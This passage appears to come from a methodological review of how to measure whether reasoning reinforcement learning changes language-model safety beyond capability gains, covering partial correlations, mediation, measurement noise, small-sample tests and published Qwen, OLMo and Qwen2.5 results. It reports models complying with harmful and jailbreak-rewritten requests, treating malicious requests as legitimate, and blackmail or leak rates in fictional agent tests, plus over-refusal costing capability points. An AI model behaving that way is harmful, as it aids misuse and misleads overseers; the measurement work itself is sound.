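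The logit scale works better when several scores are below about 20% or above about 80%. In the middle of the range, it has little effect on the results. On the invented ladder, it gives training effects of roughly +0.3 points for A and −5.1 for B. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no logit, so analysts often add half an item to both the passes and the failures. A model that passes all 100 items then gets a logit of ln(100.5 / 0.5), or 5.3, while one that passes all 1,000 items gets 7.6. A result that depends on such a rung is therefore fragile. Logistic regression on the counts of passed and failed items avoids this arbitrary adjustment.

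Using ranks also avoids assuming a straight line, but it works poorly on a short ladder. Training leaves the models in the same order on both properties, so ranks would not show B's six-point loss. A rank correlation across five models also has very little statistical power. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models omit important medical information, found a correlation of 0.10 across five models, but statistical significance would have required about 0.9.

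### Partial rank correlation for many unrelated models

Sometimes an analyst has no size ladder, only scores for 20 or 40 models from different developers, each tested once, and wants to know whether two measures are related for some reason other than capability. For example, do models that resist jailbreaks also tend to be honest, after allowing for the possibility that capable models do better at both? Using ranks instead of raw scores makes sense here because the benchmarks have different scales and nobody knows the shape of the relationship.

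Wang and colleagues control for capability with a partial rank correlation. They rank the models on capability and on the two other measures, giving tied models the average of the ranks they share. For each of the other two measures, they fit a line that predicts its rank from the capability rank and keep the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted ranks. Then they correlate the two sets of residuals.

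The next table does this for five invented models, though a real analysis would need many more. Rank 5 is the best. Both tests have a rank correlation of 0.8 with capability, so a model's predicted rank is 3 + 0.8 × (capability rank − 3).

| Model | Capability rank | Jailbreak resistance rank | Honesty rank | Jailbreak residual | Honesty residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 2 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
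| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 3 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 5 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 4 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

The two tests have a rank correlation of 0.7 with each other. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their residuals is only 0.17, so most of the agreement comes from capability. The analyst can get the same result without calculating residuals:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) / √((1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²))

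Here r₁₂ is the rank correlation between the two tests, and r₁c and r₂c are their rank correlations with capability. In the example, the partial correlation is (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.17.

Wang and colleagues rank the residuals again before correlating them, which would give a correlation of 0.30 in this example. This second ranking can bring back some of the correlation with capability that the regression removed. Among the five invented models, the jailbreak residuals have no correlation with capability, but their ranks have one of −0.1. *Are your covariates under control?* tested a related method on questionnaire data, removing the effects of age and sex. Ranking the scores after this step brought back a correlation with age and sex, while ranking them before it did not. It seems safer to rank once, at the start.

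The extra ranking made only a modest difference in Wang and colleagues' data. On a panel of 18 models, the partial correlation between refusing harmful agent tasks and resisting jailbreaks was 0.75 with the extra ranking and 0.74 without it. The partial correlation between correctly recognizing harmless agent behavior and avoiding blackmail and leaks was 0.41 with it and 0.49 without it.

The method also works on checkpoints from a single training run. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) fine-tuned language models on one task and tested successive checkpoints on several unfamiliar datasets. A checkpoint that does better on the training task will probably do better on all the others too, so the study controlled for performance on the training task before correlating the results on each pair of unfamiliar datasets. It used raw scores, whereas Wang and colleagues use ranks.

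Partial rank correlation usually fails on an untrained size ladder. If the models rank in the same order on safety and capability, as they do for property A, every residual is zero, leaving nothing to correlate. Even with many models, a correlation doesn't measure how many points of safety a developer's training added or removed.

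## What can mislead the adjusted estimate

On the invented ladder, the average adjusted change was +0.04 points for property A and −5.16 for property B. With real models, such figures can easily be off by a point or more. Reasoning RL changes capability, so holding capability constant removes part of the training's effect. Capability tests are also noisy, and with only five models, chance can substantially affect the average.

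### Capability is part of what the training changed

Analysts usually control for things that the treatment can't affect. For example, someone comparing two drugs adjusts for patients' ages, which the drugs can't change. But reasoning RL raised capability by an average of 10.4 points on the ladder, and this gain may have changed safety. If so, capability is a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects its outcome.

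The total effect of the training is the whole change in safety that it produces. The indirect effect is the part that comes through capability, and the direct effect is everything else. In a linear regression, the parts add up:

total effect = (capability slope × capability gain) + direct effect

This gives 4.2 = 4.16 + 0.04 for A and −6.2 = −1.04 − 5.16 for B. The raw change estimates the total effect, the predicted change estimates the indirect effect, and the adjusted change estimates the direct effect.

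Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) warn in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* against controlling for a mediator when estimating a total effect, because this blocks part of the effect. This mistake is usually called overcontrol bias. An analyst would make it by concluding from the +0.04 that reasoning RL had no effect on A, although all five models became safer.

Statisticians have argued about a similar puzzle, Lord's paradox, since 1967. Frederic Lord imagined a university that weighs its students in September and again in June to learn whether its dining halls affect men and women differently. Some students gain weight and others lose it, but the distribution of weights stays the same for each sex. One statistician finds no average gain for either sex and concludes that there is no effect. Another compares men and women who weighed the same in September and finds that the men gained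 more. Both describe the data correctly. If sex affects June weight partly through September weight, the first statistician has measured a total effect and the second a direct one. The university can't tell from the weights alone which effect it should care about.

### Hidden causes of both capability and safety

The split into direct and indirect effects is causal only if nothing besides model size affects both capability and safety. Cinelli and colleagues discuss the case where an unmeasured factor affects both the mediator (here, capability) and the outcome. The analyst can still estimate the total effect correctly by leaving the mediator out, but adjusting for it biases the estimate of the direct effect. The raw change in safety can therefore be reliable even when the capability-adjusted change from the same data is not.

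Instruction-following data in the RL mix is a likely factor of this kind. Suppose the developer rewarded the models for correct mathematics and also for following instructions about form and content. The instruction data could raise capability scores because the models lose fewer points for badly formatted answers. It could also raise A directly, because the models follow the safety rules in their prompts more closely. Suppose the data added 1.64 points to A directly and contributed 4 of the 10.4 capability points, and that those 4 points don't affect safety. Only the other 6.4 capability points then improve A, by 0.4 × 6.4 = 2.56. The true split is 2.56 points from capability and 1.64 from the direct effect, but the regression attributes 4.16 to capability and only 0.04 to the direct effect, so the analyst misses a real direct effect.

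The paired regression has the same weakness. If the larger models received more instruction data, both capability and A would rise more in those models, and the paired slope would be positive even if capability had no influence on A.

A large rise in instruction-following scores is a warning sign. The best remedy is to train another copy of each model, or at least of the small ones, on the instruction data alone. These copies also help explain a drop in B. If the instruction data alone lowered B by five points, that loss would still come from the developer's recipe, but not from the reasoning rewards.

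Controlling for a mediator can even reverse the sign of an effect. Cinelli and colleagues describe how babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers overall, but less often among babies with low birth weight. Smoking probably doesn't protect these babies. A non-smoker's baby must have some other reason for its low weight, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

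Comparing a model that has had reasoning RL with a similarly capable one that hasn't carries the same risk. On the ladder, rung 3 scores 62 on capability after reasoning RL, and rung 4 scores 60 before it. Rung 4 reached that level by being larger. If the developer also gave its larger models more safety training, rung 4 would be safer for a reason unrelated to capability, and the comparison would make reasoning RL look harmful.

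Testing the same models before and after training removes some hidden causes. *Selecting a Within- or Between-Subject Design for Mediation* compares experiments that measure the same people under two conditions with experiments on separate groups. Using separate groups requires stricter assumptions about hidden causes, while measuring the same people twice requires that nothing carries over from one condition to the next. Carry-over between tests is a minor worry on a ladder because taking a test doesn't alter a saved model. But testing the same models twice does not remove the effect of anything else that changed along with capability between the two checkpoints.

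*Two-Condition Within-Participant Statistical Mediation Analysis* criticizes the dominant approach to such experiments for testing each link in the chain separately without estimating the indirect effect. On a ladder of model sizes, the estimate is much more useful than the tests. Other people can check and dispute the claim that 4.16 of the 4.2 points came through capability, whereas two significant links could be compatible with almost any split.

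Safety can also affect the capability score. Training may make a model so cautious that it declines chemistry questions on a science exam and loses points. Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for a consequence of the outcome generally biases the estimate as well. If such refusals lowered the score of every trained model on the ladder by 3 points, the true capability gain would be 13.4, and A's adjusted change would be −1.16 instead of +0.04. An analyst can detect this by counting refusals on the capability tests.

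### Noise in the capability score

A benchmark score is a consequence of a model's capability, and an imperfect indicator of it. Controlling for the score therefore controls for capability only partially. How well it works depends on the score's reliability, the share of its variance across models that reflects real differences in capability. Random errors spread the capability scores out horizontally without changing the safety scores, which flattens the fitted line. On average,

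estimated slope = true slope × reliability

If the capability scores have a reliability of 0.8, A's slope of 0.4 becomes 0.32. The predicted change falls from 4.16 to 3.33, and the adjusted change rises from +0.04 to +0.87, so the adjustment leaves about 0.8 points of false gain. The error is proportional to the capability gain, so the training that raises capability most will also show the largest false effect. For B, the adjusted change moves from −5.16 to −5.37. In both cases, noise moves the adjusted change towards the raw change. Random errors in the safety scores are less harmful because they make the slope less certain but don't flatten it.

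*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, so they correlate at 0.49 over 120 days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation. Controlling for people's own ratings of the heat, which have a reliability of 0.4, leaves a significant correlation of 0.33. This false link appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

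Larger samples make such errors more likely. At a reliability of 0.8, Westfall and Yarkoni report a false positive rate of 7% for 30 observations and 25% for 30,000, even though they assume much weaker correlations in the larger sample. A comparison of five model sizes seldom yields a significant result of any kind. But an analyst who treats thousands of test items as separate observations can find a false safety gain with a very small p-value.

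The choice of test questions is usually a small source of noise. On 500 MMLU questions, Wang and colleagues found a median standard error of 1.6 points, compared with a standard deviation of 8.7 points between models. This implies a reliability of about 0.97, and they got 0.96 by comparing scores on random halves of the questions. Reliability would be lower on a ladder whose models are more alike. With a standard deviation of 4 points between models, the same standard error would imply 0.84.

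These figures describe only how consistently MMLU measures whatever it measures. Kearns points out that combining many questions can overcome the quirks of individual ones, such as confusing wording. The same is true of combining whole benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.7, a single benchmark has a reliability of 0.7 as a measure of what they all share. The average of k such benchmarks has a reliability of 0.7k / (1 + 0.7(k − 1)), which is 0.82 for two benchmarks, 0.88 for three and 0.92 for five. A reliability of 0.8 is therefore plausible for a score based on two benchmarks, and adding a third will probably help more than adding questions to the first two. The benchmarks may correlate more strongly than 0.7 across model sizes within one family.

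Noise in the capability scores biases the paired slope much more than the untrained slope, because capability gains vary less between rungs than capability itself. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points, which is ordinary for a benchmark. The untrained scores then have a reliability of 0.98, and their slope hardly changes. But each gain is the difference between two noisy scores, and the gains have a reliability of only 0.70. A's paired slope therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.35, which moves the estimated training effect from −1.0 to about +0.6. This is another reason to prefer the untrained slope as the main estimate.

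### Correcting for the noise

An errors-in-variables model corrects the slope using information about the size of the measurement errors. The simplest version divides the estimated slope by the reliability, so an estimate of 0.32 with a reliability of 0.8 becomes 0.4. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which use several indicators of capability and estimate the reliability from how well the indicators agree. These models need far more data than a ladder of model sizes provides. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, detecting a partial correlation of 0.2 with 80% power required about 200 observations when the control variable was measured perfectly, 400 when its reliability was 0.8, and 2,300 when it was 0.4.

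When there is only one indicator, they suggest repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities. They did this with personality questionnaires from 604 adults to see whether an honesty trait predicts drug use beyond five standard traits. The honesty trait did so only if the questionnaires had a reliability of at least 0.78. The average reliability estimate was 0.74, so they judged the evidence weak at best.

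The table shows the results of applying this method to a noisy version of the invented ladder. The estimated slopes are 0.32 for A and −0.08 for B.

| Assumed reliability | A slope | A adjusted | B slope | B adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.32 | +0.87 | −0.08 | −5.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | +0.50 | −0.09 | −5.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | +0.04 | −0.10 | −5.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | −0.55 | −0.11 | −5.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | −1.35 | −0.13 | −4.81 |

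A's adjusted change goes from a small gain to a small loss within a plausible range of reliabilities, so the analyst can't claim either. B's adjusted loss is about five points at every reliability in the table. Capability could explain B's whole loss only if the capability score were so noisy that its reliability was about 0.13, which would make it nearly useless.

### Significance with five rungs

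All five adjusted changes for B are negative, between −4.6 and −5.6, with an average of −5.16. A sign-flip test measures how likely an average at least this far from zero would be if the training had no direct effect. In that case, each adjusted change would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the analyst calculates the average for all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. Only the all-negative and all-positive combinations give an average at least as far from zero as −5.16, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

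A larger effect could not have given a smaller p-value. A five-rung ladder therefore can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold on this test, but a six-rung ladder can reach 2/64, or 0.031. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) uses the general form of this limit, 1/2^(q−1) for q independent groups. More data within each group doesn't lower the limit. *On the implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (2021) describes a procedure that fits a separate regression in each group and flips the signs of the resulting estimates, so each group still contributes only one sign.

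If the analyst predicted before the training that B would fall, a one-sided test is justified and gives a p-value of 1/32, or 0.031. A t-test gives a p-value below 0.0001, but it assumes that the adjusted changes follow a normal distribution, and five values are too few to check that. Neither test accounts for error in the capability slope. All five adjusted changes use the same slope, so an error in it tends to push them in the same direction, which can look like a consistent effect of training.

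Leaving out one rung at a time shows how much the slope and the result depend on any single model. The analyst drops a rung, fits the untrained line to the other four and averages their adjusted changes. The invented ladder is unsuitable for this check because its untrained scores lie exactly on a line. In the refusal example from the first section, the slope ranges from 0.57 to 0.65. The average adjusted change ranges from −0.2 to +0.9, compared with 0.3 for the full ladder, so leaving out any one model does not reveal a large effect.

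These extremes are not a confidence interval, because any two of the reduced ladders share three of their four models. When the models come from many developers, the analyst should leave out a whole developer at a time. When Wang and colleagues did this for two agent-safety benchmarks, the correlation, which was +0.02 across all 18 models, ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. With only seven models, it had been strongly negative.

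### Claiming that no effect remains

A high p-value does not show that the direct effect is zero. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between safety scores and success at retail tasks after controlling for capability. But with 18 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62 and a smaller chance of detecting a weaker one, so they don't treat the result as evidence of no link.

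To claim that no effect remains after the adjustment, an analyst needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the analyst chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, and then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the effect is below the upper margin and above the lower one. The claim is supported if both tests are significant at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins.

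In the refusal example, the interval for the average adjusted change runs from about −0.5 to +1.2 if the slope is exactly right. But the slope has a standard error of about 0.06, which, multiplied by the average capability gain of 8.8, contributes about half a point of standard error to the adjusted change. Including this uncertainty widens the interval to between −1.2 and +1.8. The developer could claim that any remaining effect is smaller than two refusals per 100 requests, but not that it is smaller than one.

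A sign-flip version of the test also works on five rungs. All five adjusted changes in the refusal example lie between −1 and +1.2. Subtracting 2 from each makes them all negative, and adding 2 makes them all positive, so each one-sided test has a p-value of 1/32. Five rungs are therefore enough to show at the 5% level that an effect is small, but too few for the two-sided test to detect an effect at that level.

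### Test items and training runs

If a model refuses 69 of 100 harmful requests, its refusal rate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. With 1,000 requests at the same rate, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. This is the uncertainty from having picked these particular requests. Bootstrapping estimates it by recalculating the refusal rate on random resamples of the requests.

Testing on more requests does not measure how much the score would change if the developer repeated the training. Reasoning RL depends on random choices, such as the order of the problems and the sampled solutions, so another run from the same starting model may end with a different refusal rate. Suppose the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 1,000 requests, the total standard error for one run is 3.4 points. Increasing the test to 10,000 requests lowers it only to 3.0,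 while adding a second training run and keeping the original 1,000 requests lowers it to about 2.5.

Even repeating the test on the same saved model can change its score, because models usually sample their answers. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, and they note that resampling items does not capture this variation either. Repeating the test across a ladder of model sizes is cheap, but repeating the training is expensive, so a developer might retrain only the two smallest sizes and assume a similar spread at the others. That assumption is a guess, but it is better than assuming that a second training run would give the same result.

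Training each of five model sizes twice still gives only five independent observations, because both runs of the 3B model, for example, start from the same parameters and share any peculiarity of that model. The analyst should average the two runs at each size before the sign-flip test.

### Slopes outside their range

The predictions for the two largest models in the invented ladder assume that the line stays straight above a capability score of 70, which cannot be checked with the untrained data. If safety rose by only 0.2 per capability point there instead of 0.4, the predicted changes for these models would be 4.8 and 2.8 instead of 5.6 each, and A's average adjusted change would be +0.76 instead of +0.04.

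The best remedy is to test a larger untrained model from the same family, which requires no extra training. If none exists, the analyst can use the average for the rungs that stayed within the range.

An analyst with only two or three untrained models may want to take the slope from another family. This is riskier than extrapolation because the slope may have the wrong sign. If the analyst applied B's slope of −0.1 to A, capability would predict a loss of 1.04 points, and A's direct gain would appear to be 5.24 points. Applying A's slope to B would double B's apparent damage, to −10.36 points.

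Such differences are realistic, since Wang and colleagues found opposite correlations for different developers. Among the more capable models they tested, which had broadly similar scores on the knowledge tests, the rate of avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios ranged from 1% to 100%. An analyst who has to borrow a slope should try slopes from several families and report the lowest and highest adjusted changes they produce. If these have opposite signs, the analyst can still report the raw change, which needs no slope.

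## Measured safety changes from reasoning training at several sizes

A direct test of how reasoning RL affects safety needs safety and capability scores for several sizes of one model, before and after the same training. Published experiments cover only parts of this. Researchers have switched written reasoning on and off in finished models, compared training stages at a single size, and tested models before and after reasoning RL at two sizes. Qwen3 models usually gave more unsafe answers with reasoning on. Reasoning RL on mathematics or code mostly had small effects on safety, and their direction depended on the starting model.

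### What switching reasoning on measures

Switching a model's written reasoning on or off shows only the effect of writing out the reasoning, which can be very different from the effect of the reasoning training.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests before reasoning training, and afterward to 25% with reasoning off and 27% with reasoning on. Switching reasoning on adds only two percentage points, but the training has already added 15. The two-point difference would be the same if the rates after training were 5% and 7%, even though training would then have made the model safer in both modes.

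### Qwen3 with reasoning on and off

Latif and colleagues gave four sizes of Qwen3 about 1,640 harmful requests from two public collections, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged one response per request in each mode. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters on SORRY-Bench, including versions of the requests that people had rewritten to get past a model's refusals. Qwen3Guard, a model that detects harmful content, judged the responses.

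The table's first four rows are from Latif and colleagues, and the last three are from Li and colleagues. All figures are percentages or percentage points. The 30B-A3B model uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

| Size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on | Change | Change if unsafe reasoning also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | +5.7 | +10.0 |
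| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | +9.1 | +13.4 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | +2.5 | +6.5 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | +1.7 | +5.2 |
| 8B | 8.8 | 11.5 | +2.7 | +6.8 |
| 30B-A3B | 6.5 | 9.3 | +2.8 | +9.0 |
| 32B | 7.0 | 13.3 | +6.3 | +14.9 |

Both teams judged the reasoning and the final answer separately, because a model can write out harmful instructions while reasoning and then refuse. Unsafe reasoning is a real risk in an open model, since users can read it. But a model with reasoning off has no reasoning to judge, so counting unsafe reasoning can only raise the unsafe rate for the mode with reasoning on. The change in unsafe answers is a fairer measure of whether the model decides differently. Li and colleagues report that reasoning increased the 32B model's unsafe rate by a factor of 3.1. The factor is 1.9 when only the answers are counted.

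At 8B, the increase in unsafe answers could be due to chance. Latif and colleagues compared the two modes on the requests that received an answer in both, and found increases of 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 points, listed from the smallest model to the largest. The first three are statistically significant, but the 8B increase has a p-value of 0.0535. If unsafe reasoning is also counted, the increase is significant at every size.

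The size of the increase depends heavily on the judge. For the 8B model, Claude Haiku recorded 1.7 points more unsafe answers over both collections. Llama Guard 2 recorded a rise from 3.6% to 9.1% on AILuminate. SORRY-Bench's own judge, which scores whether a response complies with the request, recorded a rise from 37.1% to 58.6% on that benchmark. All three judges found an increase at all four model sizes, so the direction of the change is better established than its magnitude.

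Reasoning doesn't have this effect on every model. In Li and colleagues' test, GLM-4.5-Air, a model from another developer, gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of requests with reasoning off and 9.1% with it on.

### Why other measurements disagree

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeRBench* that the effect of reasoning on Qwen3's safety varied with model size. Switching reasoning on made the 0.6B model riskier, as in Latif and colleagues' experiment. It made the mid-sized models safer: their answers were milder and gave less practical help, and they refused more often. At 235B, it increased risk again. Gao and colleagues attribute this increase to an "always-help" tendency, because the largest model often treated malicious requests as if they had a legitimate purpose.

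The disagreement at middle sizes may come partly from what the researchers measured. Latif and Li and their colleagues counted unsafe answers, while Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the risk of each answer from 0 to 3. Suppose a model gives 10 unsafe answers to 100 requests with reasoning off, all rated 3, and 15 with reasoning on, all rated 1. The number of unsafe answers rises by half, but the average rating over all 100 answers falls from 0.30 to 0.15. GPT-4o's ratings seem reliable, since they matched human annotators' ranking of pairs of answers in 98.9% of cases.

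The studies also used different requests. Gao and colleagues used 1,128 queries, balanced across six subjects and three levels of severity, while almost three quarters of Latif and colleagues' requests came from AILuminate. Reasoning may improve safety on some kinds of request and reduce it on others. In Li and colleagues' experiments, reasoning made Qwen3 less safe on most ordinary harmful requests but safer when an attacker had written the first words of the model's response.

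Latif and colleagues allowed 12,000 tokens, and at least 98% of the responses with reasoning contained an answer, so unfinished responses can't explain their results. They also always took the most probable next token when generating responses, whereas the other two teams used the developers' recommended or default settings. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement each explains.

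The findings on size itself also conflict. With reasoning on, the average risk rating of the Qwen3 models in *SafeRBench*, rescaled to 0–100, fell from 65.4 at 0.6B to 4.3 at 32B and then rose to 20.7 at 235B. That rise comes from a single model, so it is weak evidence that safety declines beyond some size. Li and colleagues tested 32 open models and found no consistent relation between size and safety. Gemma models became safer with size, but in most families, including Qwen, the larger models were more vulnerable.

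Li and colleagues tried several attacks on each collection of requests and scored each model by the highest success rate. This worst-case score can hide a strong relation between size and safety, as Latif and colleagues' results for Qwen3 with reasoning off illustrate. Compliance with the original SORRY-Bench requests fell from 68.8% at 0.6B to 37.1% at 8B. With the most effective of 20 ways of rewriting the requests for each model, compliance was 95.3% at 0.6B and 92.6% at 8B. The same four models would therefore have a steep capability slope on the original requests and a nearly flat one in the worst case, so an analyst should choose between the two measures before fitting a line.

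### Training stages at one size

Comparing training stages comes closer to measuring the effect of training. Latif and colleagues tested twelve versions of OLMo 3 at 7 billion parameters. The developer trained two branches from the same base model, Instruct for ordinary chat and Think for reasoning. Each branch went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

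| Version | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after preference training | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after preference training | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Think, after RL | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 |
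| RL-Zero, code | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| RL-Zero, mix | 20.2 | 25.8 |

The finished Think model gave more unsafe answers than the finished Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Most of what made the Think branch less safe happened before reinforcement learning. The gap was already 5.9 and 9.0 points after fine-tuning, and the last stage of the Think branch made the model safer on both benchmarks.

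Of the twelve, the mathematics version of RL-Zero comes closest to testing reasoning RL alone. It was 3.9 points safer than the base model on SORRY-Bench and 3.8 points less safe on AILuminate. Both differences are less than two standard errors, so there is no clear effect in either direction.

The choice of reward mattered much more. Reinforcement learning on instruction following cut unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 10.3%, while the general version raised them to 55.7%. Instruction-following data in a reasoning recipe could therefore have a large hidden effect. Part of every difference between the base model and the RL-Zero versions may also come from the prompts, because the base model received plain text to continue and the trained versions received a chat format.

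Counting missing answers differently can reverse a result. VibeThinker-3B is a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B. On AILuminate, 18.3% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 15.5% for the original chat model. But only 63.8% of VibeThinker's responses contained an answer. If Latif and colleagues had counted the missing answers as safe, its unsafe rate would have been 11.7%, and it would have looked safer than the original.

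### Before and after reasoning RL

The most direct evidence comes from Cho, Song and colleagues (2025). *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* compares six Qwen2.5 models before and after reasoning RL and concludes that the training maintains safety. Five of the models had 7 billion parameters and one had 32 billion. The training rewarded correct mathematics in five cases and working code in one. Cho and colleagues trained three of the models themselves and took the other three from public releases.

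Each model responded to 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets. One automatic judge labelled each response harmful or not, and another graded its harmfulness from 0 to 4. Across all six comparisons, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 4.1. The average grade fell by 0.019, with an interval from a fall of 0.040 to a rise of 0.006.

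Cho and colleagues tested only whether harm had increased, and got p-values of 1.000 and 0.971. The narrow intervals are better evidence because they seem to rule out a sizeable average increase. However, they are narrow because there were thousands of responses, and there were only six models. The separate results look quite different from the average. The next table combines the five datasets, weighted by number of prompts, and reproduces the average fall of about 3.2 points.

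| Starting model | Rewarded task | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 26.0 | 28.6 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | 14.5 | 15.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first method | Mathematics | 59.8 | 51.0 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, second method | Mathematics | 59.8 | 39.4 | −20.4 |

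The rate of harmful responses rose in four of the six comparisons, by an average of 2.4 points. The overall fall comes entirely from two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms. This specialist mathematics model had responded harmfully to most of the prompts before the training. Even the improvement in these two versions is uncertain, because the second judge's grades barely changed. For the version whose harmful responses fell by 20 points, the average grade fell by only 0.09 out of 4.

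The three Instruct comparisons are therefore more relevant to anyone deploying a chat model, since those models had some safety behaviour to lose. Cho and colleagues trained two of them on mathematics with the same algorithm, so their results can be compared across sizes. Harmful responses rose by 2.3 points at 7B and 4.0 at 32B, and the average grade rose by 0.09 and 0.19, respectively. The increase at 32B is more than three standard errors, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it.

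This still doesn't show that larger models lose more safety. The strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model also appears to have differed between sizes, at 0.0001 for 7B and 0.001 for 32B. Each size had only one training run.

Controlling for capability would probably not remove the two increases in harmful responses. Before the training, the 32B chat model gave fewer harmful responses than the 7B one, so a line fitted to the two models would show harm falling as capability rises. If the training raised capability, the harmful response rate should therefore have fallen, and adjusting for capability would make the increases larger. But two models are too few to establish a slope, and Cho and colleagues' three capability tests all cover mathematics.

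The increases are small compared with the effect of imitation. Cho and colleagues also tested two public models whose developers had trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate written solutions. These models had harmful rates of 25.0% and 44.1%, compared with 9.8% for the starting model and 13.8% after reasoning RL. The training data differed as well as the method, but an analyst who groups together all models marketed as "reasoning models" could easily attribute damage from imitation to reinforcement learning.

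### The argument that safety should not change

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little change. They treat a response as following one of several paths, each with its own chance of success and of being safe. Training that rewards success and penalizes distance from the starting model should end with these probabilities:

new probability of a path = old probability × exp(g / β) / Z

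Here g is the path's chance of success, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Successful paths become more common. If they are on average as safe as the others, the model's overall safety stays the same.

That condition is an assumption, and if it fails, the proof gives only a weak limit. The safety rate can then change by at most the square root of the χ² divergence, which measures how far the path probabilities have moved. If only successful paths remain after training, and they had a combined probability of one quarter before it, the divergence is 1/0.25 − 1 = 3 and the limit is √3, or about 1.73. A safety rate can't change by more than 1, so this limit doesn't rule out any possible change.

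The formula also describes each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for mathematics problems and harmful requests. Training on mathematics can therefore change answers to harmful requests that were not in the training data, and the increases in the Instruct models suggest that it sometimes does.

### Capability and safety across Qwen3

None of these experiments relates safety to capability across more than two sizes. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for making reasoning models safer, but also reports scores for the unmodified Qwen3 models. In the table, the harmful rate is the average of three benchmarks judged by Llama Guard 3, and the reasoning score is the average accuracy on three mathematics tests and GPQA.

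| Size | Reasoning score | Harmful responses | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 45.0 | 62.6 | 5.2 |
| 1.7B | 64.9 | 46.6 | 1.2 |
| 4B | 74.5 | 29.8 | 0.8 |
| 8B | 76.1 | 26.0 | 0.4 |

If we reverse the harmful rate so that higher means safer, the four models rank in the same order on safety and reasoning, giving a rank correlation of +1. The larger models also refused fewer harmless prompts, so they didn't become safer by refusing everything. A straight line through the four points rises by about 1.15 points of safety per point of reasoning score.

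A perfect rank correlation among four models is weak evidence, since it would happen by chance one time in 24. It also can't separate the effect of capability from that of size. The most important limitation is that all four models had already been through Qwen's reasoning training. Their scores show how the finished models differ, but measuring what the training changed would also require scores from before it.

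The sizes in a model family may not share a training method. Developers often train small models to imitate a larger reasoning model instead of training each one with reinforcement learning, and Cho and colleagues' results suggest that the two methods affect safety very differently. An analyst should check how the developer trained each size before treating a released family as a set of models that differ only in size.

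The Qwen3 line does not hold outside the Qwen3 family. Lee and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. The 7B version has a reasoning score of 69.2, for which the Qwen3 line predicts about 37% harmful responses, but the measured rate was 57.9%.

### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have applied one reasoning RL recipe across a full range of model sizes, tested safety before and after, and adjusted the change for capability. The closest substitute is Cho and colleagues' pair of chat models, which covers only two sizes and has unequal penalties. There is therefore no reliable estimate yet of how much reasoning RL changes safety beyond what the gain in capability predicts.

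The missing experiment would start from at least six sizes of a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. A base model has little safety training to lose, so any harm from reasoning training might not show up in its results. Every size would receive the same problems, rewards, penalty and number of training steps. The capability tests would cover more than mathematics, and the safety results would include the share of responses with a valid answer.

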